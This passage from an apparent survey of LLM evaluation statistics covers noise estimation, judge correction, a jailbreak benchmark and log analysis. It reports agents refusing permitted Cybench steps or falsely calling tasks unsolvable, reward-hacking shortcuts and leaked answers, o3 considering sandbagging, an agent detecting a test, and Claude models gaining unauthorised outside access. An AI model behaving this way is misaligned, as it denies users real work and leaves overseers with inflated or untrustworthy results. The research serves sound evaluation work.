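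Correcting the interval afterwards is difficult when there are few sources. Resampling whole sources from the evaluated set gave 95% intervals that contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, since the variation between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Widening the usual interval with a ρ estimated from other data brought the figure to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator can get that estimate without running a new pilot if earlier teams published their item-level results. A new pilot may need more model calls than the evaluation, as Qiu's did on GSM-Symbolic, with 2,560 calls against 1,600.

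The correction worked less well for pass@16, which counts an item as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the target only 76% of the time. Qiu studied the scores of single models. When two models answer the same problems, some of the variation between templates should cancel in the paired differences, so a comparison would probably lose less precision than these figures suggest.

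## Measurements of noise in real evaluations

In 2024 Lukošiūtė plotted several models' scores on the GPQA science questions. A plot of one run per model seemed to show a ranking, but a plot of ten runs per model, with intervals around the scores, did not. Researchers have since measured the noise on many benchmarks and traced it to the choice of items, variation in the model's answers, the prompt and the judge. Most published error bars account for only some of these sources.

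### Every pair of models on a benchmark

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of item-level results to calculate the paired standard error of the difference between every pair of models on each of many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. Where models had answered each item several times, Wang also separated data noise from prediction noise. Miller had recommended averaging several answers per item, and these measurements show how much that helps with real models.

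The total noise turned out to be easy to predict. On most benchmarks, when two models have similar scores,

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy of either model and n is the number of items. This is the same as the standard error of one model's score. With separate sets of items for the two models, it would be √2 times larger. The rule fits the earlier example with 164 items, where model A's own standard error was 2.8 points and the paired standard error of its lead was 2.7. Someone who has only two published totals can therefore approximate a paired test.

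Wang explains the rule with a simple theory. Suppose each item has a success rate u that is the same for both models, and the models answer independently. The difference between their scores on that item then has variance 2u(1 − u). Suppose also that most items are either easy or hard for models of this strength, so that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1. The average of 2u(1 − u) over this distribution is exactly p(1 − p).

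This theory assumes that the two models have identical success rates on every item, so all the noise in the comparison is prediction noise. Real pairs of models also have some data noise, but the rule often holds even when data noise is the larger part. The rule is better supported as an observed pattern than as a consequence of the theory.

At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per item from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition narrows the interval only a little, but they studied the scores of single models, where differences in difficulty between items count in full. In a paired comparison, most of those differences cancel while the prediction noise of the two models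 adds up, so repeated answers are much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one.

For HumanEval and models that score around 50%, Wang gives these approximate figures in percentage points:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
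| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. Wang re-examined two training runs that started from the same saved model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified during training. Run B scored higher than run A throughout. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference, and a paired analysis gave z = 1.7, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) raised z to 3.5.

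The improvement is about what the formulas predict. Wang estimated that the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise, so its variance was about 36 times as large. In units of the data variance, averaging five results cuts the total variance from 37 to 36/5 + 1 = 8.2. The standard error falls by a factor of 2.1, which would raise z from 1.7 to 3.6. However, the averaged result compares A and B over a stretch of training, and doesn't establish that any particular checkpoint of B is better than the matching one of A.

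Wang reports some exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, although the total was similar. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance give nearly independent answers, so the noise is larger than the rule predicts. All the data came from tests of correctness. Wang also did not correct for related items, such as several questions about one passage, so the rule would probably give intervals that are too narrow for a benchmark like DROP.

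Averaging many answers also measures only average accuracy, which is not always what a user needs. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. B's average accuracy is 50% and A's is 10%. But if the user can check answers automatically, as with formal proofs, and can make many attempts, A will eventually solve nearly every problem, while B will still solve only half.

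### What repeated runs leave out

Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report how much the total score varies. This measures prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same items.

Wang illustrates the problem with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers, so the spread between runs is zero. A different set of 100 similar questions would typically change A's score by about five. B's lead of two questions is therefore weak evidence that it is better at such questions, even though the lead appears in every run.

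A plot of scores during training has the same limitation, since developers test every checkpoint on the same items. It can still be a fair guide when prediction noise is much larger than data noise, as in the SWE-bench example, but developers can't tell from the plot alone whether that is the case.

The spread of a few totals is also an imprecise measure of prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, Wang compared it with an item-level estimate, which averages the variance between answers to each item. Both methods are right on average, but the estimates from totals had about 500 times the variance. They typically missed the true noise variance by about 70%, compared with about 3% for the item-level estimates. The item-level method is more precise because it averages 100 separate measurements of how much the answers vary, instead of relying on five totals. Evaluators who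 save item-level results can use it without running any more queries.

If an evaluator estimates data noise by averaging five answers per item, the averages still contain a fifth of the prediction noise. On MATH500, Wang found that ignoring this remainder caused errors of about 70% in the estimated data noise of a paired comparison. Adding more items did not help, because every item had the same bias.

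Training also introduces randomness. Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed used to train them. On one benchmark, nq, more pairs differed significantly than chance in the items and answers would explain, while on HellaSwag fewer did than chance would explain. If a developer trains one model with a new method and one with the old method, the seeds alone can produce a significant difference. The two models would differ, but the result would not show that the new method is better.

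### Judges and prompts

When a judge grades the answers, the score also depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts both as part of what it calls total evaluation error. Its method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed partly for tests graded by human raters. A researcher scores the same items with several judges and wordings, then estimates how much each factor and each combination of two factors contributes to the variance in scores.

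Leaving out temperature and repeated answers, the variance of the average score is approximately

Var = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_prompt×judge/(VM) + …

for N items, V wordings and M judges. The term σ²_judge is large if some judges are more lenient than others overall. The item × judge term is large if judges disagree about particular answers, and the prompt × judge term is large if a change of wording affects some judges more than others.

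The usual standard error reflects only the variation between items. Adding items reduces that part of the error but not σ²_judge/M, the variance due to differences in leniency among judges, so the usual interval narrows while much of the error remains. Suppose item scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, judges' overall leniency has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the evaluator uses one judge. With 100 items, the usual standard error is 4.0 points and the correct one is 5.0. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error contains the average over all such judges about 88% of the time. With 2,500 items, the two standard errors are 0.8 and 3.1 points, and the interval contains that average about 39% of the time.

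Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judges scored 4,676 of these matches using five wordings, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. Intervals based on one combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time. This result shows how poorly one combination can represent the others, but it does not measure whether any of them agreed with the human voters.

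Judges were the largest source of noise in a safety test. Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had three judges grade 141 responses from four models. The three terms that involve judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, including 12% from wordings that affected the judges differently. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the responses were safe, and the disagreements were concentrated in the few borderline cases.

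In this application and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide. These exact figures are less certain than the general problem, because three judges provide little information about how much judges vary. When any one judge was removed from the safety analysis, the judges' share was between 68% and 83%. MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

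Results were very different on MMLU, where a program checks multiple-choice answers without a judge. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance, and the prompt terms together made up 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing had left out a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many incomplete responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%. The measured prompt effect therefore depends on which prompts the researcher accepts as equivalent, and another laboratory could easily be using a prompt like the excluded one.

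Evaluators can use these estimates to decide where to spend money. For the AILuminate test, moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as when Messing used the same number of queries to cover more items and, once those ran out, more wordings.

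Developers can also exploit noise by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues documented 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model launched. Messing simulated the advantage from 27 such entries and projected it to the number of votes a model typically has at launch. The advantage was 10 Elo points, the unit of Arena's rating scale, with human voters. It rose to 41 points when a single model judge with one prompt wording replaced the voters, because extra matches don't remove that judge's biases. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced it to 7 points.

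### Correcting a judge with human labels

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the effect of their disagreements but doesn't remove any bias they share. If every judge scores long answers too high, the average score for those answers will also be too high, and finding that bias requires human grades.

A method from 2023 called prediction-powered inference combines a judge's scores on every item with human grades on a random subset. In its simplest form,

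corrected score = average judge score on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 1,000 answers. People grade a random 100 of them and accept 66, while the judge accepts 72 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate was 6 points too high on this subset, so the corrected score is 64%.

The standard error must also include the uncertainty in that 6-point correction, which comes from only 100 human-graded answers. If the judge wrongly accepted 10 of them and wrongly rejected 4, the corrected standard error is about 3.8 points. Treating the judge's 1,000 grades as correct would give 1.4 points, which is far too small. Using only the 100 human grades would give 4.7 points, so the judge's grades are still useful.

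The evalstats package, from Arawjo, applies this correction to averages, confidence intervals and nine common statistical tests. It gives the judge's scores less weight when they match the human grades poorly. The benefit is equivalent to having more human grades:

n_eff = n_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − n_lab/N))

Here n_lab is the number of items with human grades, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. In the example ρ² is about 0.46, so 100 human grades combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 172 human grades alone. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

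Many researchers instead measure how well a judge agrees with people on a small sample and, if agreement is high, run their tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a judge's systematic bias is easier to detect when its random error is small, and a significance test can't distinguish that bias from a real difference. For right-or-wrong grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a case with an agreement score of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

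Arawjo also tested the correction on 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from six providers graded the same essays, and their average score showed what is conventionally called substantial agreement with the human raters. But a test on the raw averages found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The models had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. The corrected test, which used human grades for 30 essays per topic, gave p = 0.31.

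Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, randomly choosing which essays had human grades each time. The corrected method produced a false finding in 3.7% of the repeats, while the uncorrected test gave the same false result whichever essays were chosen. People wrote the essays, but the same error could easily occur when comparing language models whose answers differ in style. The case also shows a limit of Messing's advice to average over judges, since six judges together still produced a false result.

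The correction requires people to grade a random sample of answers, because a sample of the most interesting or difficult ones would give a misleading estimate of the judge's bias. When several models answer the same items, people should grade every model's answer to each sampled item. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per model and does not report corrected statistics for fewer than 15. Evaluators must also adjust the judge's prompt on separate data, for the same reason that they tune a model's prompt on separate items.

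The method assumes the human grades are correct. If the graders are careless, or share the judge's preference for long answers, the corrected score will be wrong. The current version of evalstats also can't combine the correction with repeated runs, so an evaluator with both kinds of data must use only one or do the statistics another way.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compares models' responses to hazardous requests before and after evaluators rewrite the requests as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses from eight open-weight models rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

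Maple and colleagues call this release a design study, a first run that measures how much each stage adds to the variance so that they can plan the next version. The stages include the choice of attacks, requests and models, the automatic evaluator, the human graders and the grading rules. Running them together revealed problems that a standard error over the requests would not reflect.

The largest source of error was the automatic evaluator, a group of language models. Compared with human labels, it judged 16.4% of unsafe responses to be safe and 37.9% of safe responses to be unsafe. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which increases false alarms. They warn readers not to treat the unsafe-response rates as precise, and they grade models relative to a reference model so that some of the shared error cancels. Errors that depend on the length or format of a response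 may not cancel.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's responses as a whole. An evaluator that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if every response were safe, but the reported rates were only 11.1% and 18.7%. The human-labelled set probably contained harder cases. It came from 15 requests and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models. Maple and colleagues had also used that set to choose the evaluator. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores. Human labels on a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, which prediction-powered inference requires, would make a correction possible.

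The human labels also had some uncertainty. Nine people graded an initial 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (reliability 0.88). They agreed less on the two ratings behind that decision, which were whether the response treated the hazard as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave practical help (0.63). One person then labelled the other 819 responses.

The samples for each hazard were also small. The benchmark has 24 requests per hazard, so the eight models gave 192 responses per hazard before any jailbreak. The lowest unsafe rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, corresponds to three responses. Three models appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues could not determine whether the models had recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or replied in a form that the evaluator misread.

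MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels and a new evaluator for the next version. Only authorised reviewers can see the details of the current evaluator, because developers could otherwise tune their models to satisfy it. Other researchers therefore can't check how much of a model's result came from the evaluator.

### When inconsistency is the result

Prediction noise makes an average less precise, and it also matters in itself to someone who relies on every answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across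 repeated tries and related versions.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. But a company that wants to automate a task needs to know the lower figure, and it can't calculate that figure from the average, which doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same questions every time.

The selection of questions makes the models look less reliable than they would on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results may also be a poor guide to consistency on simple text tasks. The researchers have released about a fifth of the questions, which limits how much of the evaluation outsiders can repeat.

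### What each kind of error bar covers

Messing reviewed published benchmarks and found that many error bars reflect only the variation between repeated runs. MLE-bench and PaperBench report standard errors across runs, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working in a computer terminal, uses the variation between attempts at each task. For its system cards, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem, which it acknowledges "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

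For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models using six scaffolds. Of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, four had published intervals that did not overlap. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on repeated runs as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Such intervals are still appropriate for checking a published score by rerunning the same tasks with the same set-up, as Ye explains in work on fixed benchmarks.

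| Error bar | Choice of items | Variation in the model's answers | Choice of prompt or scaffold | Systematic errors by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated runs on the same items | No | Yes | No | No |
| Standard error over items, one answer each | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Standard error over items, several answers averaged | Yes | The part that averaging leaves | No | No |
| Total evaluation error, with several prompts and judges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only where the judges disagree |
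| Interval corrected with human labels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, relative to the human graders |

SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without intervals, but readers can estimate the noise with Wang's rule. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error for two models that score around 70% is about 2.0 points, so a lead of less than 4 points is not significant when each model has attempted every task once. This estimate covers the choice of tasks and the variation in the models' answers, but not the choice of scaffold.

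## Published outputs and what people find by reading them

Someone has to read what the models wrote to find broken tasks, because a broken task may not widen the error bars. If the answer key is wrong, every model loses the same points on every run, and the interval around the score stays narrow. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the outputs from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from airline customers, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks.

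Outsiders can do this work only if evaluators publish the model outputs. Biderman and colleagues called for publication in 2024, but the International Network's 2026 guidance recommends only that evaluators keep the outputs.

### Uses of published outputs

Researchers usually report τ-Bench results as pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task on all of k independent attempts. If an agent tried a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

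pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^5 is 6/56, or 11%, although the agent succeeded 75% of the time. Anyone who has the result of every attempt can compute this for any k up to n. Someone who has only the average success rate can't.

Saved outputs also let researchers re-score a model after a grading mistake. Kirgis and colleagues cite two recent mistakes. CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. A scoring bug in another benchmark, HCAST, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

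Item-level results let third parties run paired tests and study models they can't afford to run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers at the British and American government institutes and several other organisations, uses the example of a run of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. The agents made ten attempts at each challenge and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Reading a sample of the results costs far less than repeating the full run, which could use a billion tokens.

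Outputs also help explain a low score. According to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Researchers at the AI research lab Transluce raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A developer who saw only the original score might have trained the model further on security instead.

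### What a useful record contains

For a multiple-choice question, the record can be short. This invented one is for the question about Earth's core:

```
item:              ARC-Easy, Earth's core
prompt:            (exact text sent to the model)
raw output:        "The answer is iron."
extracted answer:  none
correct answer:    B
score:             0
```

The model answered correctly, but the scoring code failed to match "iron" with option B. A reader needs the raw output to tell this error from an ordinary wrong answer, and the extracted answer to see where the code failed.

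An agent's record, which researchers call a log or transcript, is much longer. Kirgis and colleagues divide it into what the agent receives, what it does and what it submits. The agent receives the task, its tools, any system prompt and the rules for when to stop. These come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. The middle part contains each reasoning step, each tool call and its result, including error messages. The last part should include the grading as well as the submission. If a judge graded the work, a reader needs the judge's instructions, the text it received and its decision.

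Error messages are easy to leave out of logs, but they can reveal flaws in a benchmark. Dubois and colleagues mention an example from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which hinted to the model that it was being tested. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Researchers noticed the problem only after the benchmark was in use, and nobody could have spotted it in logs that omitted the error messages.

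Readers need more of the record for some questions than for others. To tell whether an agent cheated, for example, they need to see all the instructions it received, because those instructions may have allowed an action that looks like a shortcut.

### Public collections and formats

The leaderboards SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which rank agents that write code or operate a computer, have begun to publish logs along with scores. Messing's data cover 22,198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Qiu's cover results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. WildChat contains a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. It has no tasks or scores, so it is more useful for studying how people use a model than for checking a benchmark.

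The largest gap in published outputs is in developers' tests of their own models. Kirgis and colleagues object that companies announcing a new model ask the public to trust its benchmark results without evidence. They want logs released by default, with restricted access where necessary.

Logs have no common format. The AI Security Institute's framework, Inspect, saves them in a structure that a companion library called Inspect Scout can search. Transluce's Docent and Apollo Research's Revealer are other tools for the same job. Kirgis and colleagues think this variety is useful for now, because it stops the field from settling too early on a poor format, but they want the tools to exchange logs. Differences in format matter less for simple tables of right and wrong answers, since packages such as evalci already read more than one format.

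### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

In each τ-Bench Airline task, a language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues used logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often. The second pattern can point to a faulty answer key, because a stronger model may follow the policy more closely and lose points when the key contradicts it. They then gave two judge models the prompt, log, submission and answer key for failed runs, and asked whether each submission should have counted as correct. Finally, people checked every task.

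In nine of the faulty tasks, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded all 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task benchmark, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Almost all of this increase comes from dividing by fewer tasks. On average, the agents reliably solved the equivalent of 10.4 tasks out of 50 before the exclusion and 10 out of 25 after it, so the faulty tasks had contributed only about 0.4. The original benchmark therefore had a practical ceiling of about 50%, which readers of the leaderboard had no way of knowing.

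The corrected score may be a little too high, because the judges were instructed to stop if the benchmark had marked a run as a success. A task that gave credit for a wrong action would therefore have stayed in the set. Each of the 25 remaining tasks is worth 4 percentage points, so the corrected score of any one agent is also imprecise.

A team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks by hand. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis, and compared the results:

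| Checker | Tasks flagged | Of these, also on the list of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

If Kirgis and colleagues had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have discarded 12 tasks that they considered sound and kept two faulty ones. The models' real miss rates may be higher, because people made the final list after the model judges had produced a first version and may have been influenced by it. The duplicated work also supports one of the paper's proposals, a public register of known faults in each benchmark.

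The logs contained information about the agents as well as the tasks. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure the ratio precisely, but an airline choosing between the two would want to know about a difference this large, which the pass^5 scores don't show.

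### Refusals and shortcuts

Dubois and colleagues started reading their Cybench logs because the scores were unexpectedly low. In some, the agent had declined to take a necessary step, calling it too dangerous, or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few more cases but missed many, because models word their refusals in different ways. So the researchers had a language model sort each log into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and persistent refusal.

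They counted refusals for each model but did not publish a corrected Cybench score, so the size of the effect is unknown. Correcting for refusals also requires deciding whether to count them as failures or drop them. Suppose an agent solves 120 of 400 attempts and refuses 80. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 37.5% if they are dropped. The lower score is right for a customer who will use the model as it is. The higher score is closer to what the model can do, though it may still overstate this if the refusals were mostly on the harder tasks. An evaluator can easily report both scores.

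Agents can also get credit they haven't earned. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST used a language model to search its old evaluation logs for shortcuts and had people confirm each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault, and o3 passed two after looking up a later version of the software. Counting these as failures would lower the two scores by 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 got three answers from solutions posted online, and o3 got one.

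The effect may have been larger on CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit known software weaknesses. Several models found another way to produce the result the scoring program checked for. CAISI used only 15 of these tasks, so a loophole in one task can raise a model's score by nearly 7 percentage points.

Counting every detected shortcut as a failure gives an upper bound on how much these cases could have inflated the scores, because the models might have solved some of the tasks without the shortcut. But CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, and it tested models from 2025 and earlier. Unsuccessful attempts at shortcuts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. These attempts did not affect the scores, but they are relevant to deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

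In these examples, broken tasks and faulty scoring code changed scores much more than shortcuts did. That may not be true in general. People write about the benchmarks where they found a problem, so a doubled score is probably far from typical. Nobody has yet read the outputs of a random selection of benchmarks to see how many of those benchmarks are sound.

Reading logs can also reveal that a correct result is worth less than it appears. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in which software maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests, for reasons including poor code quality and failure to follow the project's standards. In a safety test by Apollo Research, o3's written reasoning showed it considering underperforming on purpose. It then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if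 it had never considered this.

### How to read outputs systematically

The evaluator should first decide what the reading is for, because this determines which mistakes matter. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. The search should then miss as little as possible, and people can discard the false alarms. If the question is how far refusals lowered a score, false alarms and missed cases both distort the answer.

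The next step is the small trial run that Biderman and colleagues recommend. It can catch missing tools, as well as bugs in generating or reading answers.

After the full run, the evaluator needs a random sample and a set of logs chosen because something looks odd. The random sample is for estimating how common a problem is. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen failures turn out to be refusals, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of refusals among all failures is 12% to 32%. The chosen logs can't support an estimate like this, but they turn up more faults per hour of reading. Dubois and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues suggest where to look:

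| Logs to read | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Tasks that almost every model fails | Wrong answer key or missing tool |
| Successes after very few steps | Unintended shortcut |
| Runs that hit a limit on steps or tokens | Limit too low, or an agent stuck in a loop |
| Runs with error messages | Broken or missing software |
| Hard tasks solved by a model that fails easier ones | Leaked answer, or a fault in the easier tasks |

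A random sample is unlikely to catch rare behaviour, as NIST warns. Someone who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 SWE-bench logs, chosen at random, would have had a 59% chance of missing all five unearned passes.

While reading, the evaluator takes notes and gradually turns them into categories, with definitions clear enough for another person to apply. An "other" category helps catch cases nobody expected. The definitions can change the result. Some models in the Cybench study gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues counted this as avoiding the task without openly refusing. Another researcher could reasonably call it a lack of ability, and would report fewer refusals from the same logs.

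A second reader should therefore label some of the same logs without seeing the first reader's labels. The two human teams that checked τ-Bench Airline agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since each team flagged about half the tasks. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64 here. That is reasonable agreement, but even careful people differed on nine tasks. A single reader's labels would have hidden this uncertainty.

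When there are too many logs for people to read, the evaluator can use a scanner, a program that searches logs for a particular behaviour by looking for fixed words or using a language model. To check the scanner, people label a separate set of logs and compute its precision (the share of flagged logs that contain the behaviour) and recall (the share of logs containing the behaviour that are flagged).

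Precision depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of the logs that contain the behaviour (its recall) and 2% of those that don't. On a test set with 100 logs of each kind, it flags 95 correctly and 2 wrongly, a precision of 98%. In a collection of 10,000 logs where 100 contain the behaviour, it flags 95 correctly and 198 wrongly, a precision of 32%. An evaluator who counted the flagged logs would report the behaviour as almost three times as common as it is. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced test set, which is a sensible way to find a scanner's mistakes, but the precision measured on it doesn't apply to the full collection.

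Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.998 out of 1 on 400 samples. The result is less solid than it looks because a single researcher on the project labelled the samples, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence but gives the result for Sonnet 4 in the next. The team also changed a definition after seeing the errors, then tested the scanner against the same labelled set again. A fresh sample would have been a better test of the final version.

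Critics object that scanners bring back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results only partly support this, since both judges flagged many tasks that people considered sound. Scanners are safest when used to choose what people should read.

A scanner also can't find incidents in logs that it never receives. Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of logs that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web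 addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million logs that it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding known cases is a useful check, but with only four of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 100%.

Finally, the evaluator compares how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed attempts. If it occurs only in failures, as with the guesses on Cybench, it can't have inflated the score. If agents that write their own tests succeed more often, this doesn't prove that writing tests helps, because better models may do both more often.

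Many papers print only two or three outputs that the authors chose. Such examples help explain what a category means, but they are weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In a set of 1,000 logs, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time will supply about ten examples, which is more than enough to fill a page. The reader can't tell how many other logs the authors looked at or what those logs contained. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to base conclusions on figures for the whole set of logs. If the outputs are public, readers can also draw their own random sample. One confirmed case is enough, however, to show that something can happen at all.

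### Reasons to withhold outputs

ISED worries that published test questions may leak into training data and that some test content is dangerous. Both concerns apply to outputs as well. An agent with internet access can also find published answers during the test, as GPT-5 did with the Cybench solutions, even if its training ended before anyone posted them. Conversations with real users contain personal information, and companies worry that competitors will learn from their logs.

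Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing a table of each model's score on each numbered item, with labels showing which items come from the same source. The table contains no questions, answers or dangerous instructions, but it is enough to run paired tests and compute clustered standard errors. Readers can't use it to check whether the scores are right. To make that possible, evaluators could release the full outputs for a random sample of items and retire those items from later tests.

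Personal details are the easiest to deal with, because evaluators can remove them before release. Most benchmark logs contain few of them, since the customer in a test like τ-Bench is simulated.

Delaying the release of outputs suits benchmarks whose creators regularly replace the questions, because the old answers no longer help anyone cheat. But people may rely on a faulty score during the delay. If half the tasks in a benchmark are broken, customers need to know while they are choosing a model.

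Kirgis and colleagues recommend gated access, in which independent evaluators can read logs that the public can't. This is the best option for logs that contain dangerous content or trade secrets. It can also benefit the company that shares its logs. For example, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some logs.

### Gated access at Anthropic

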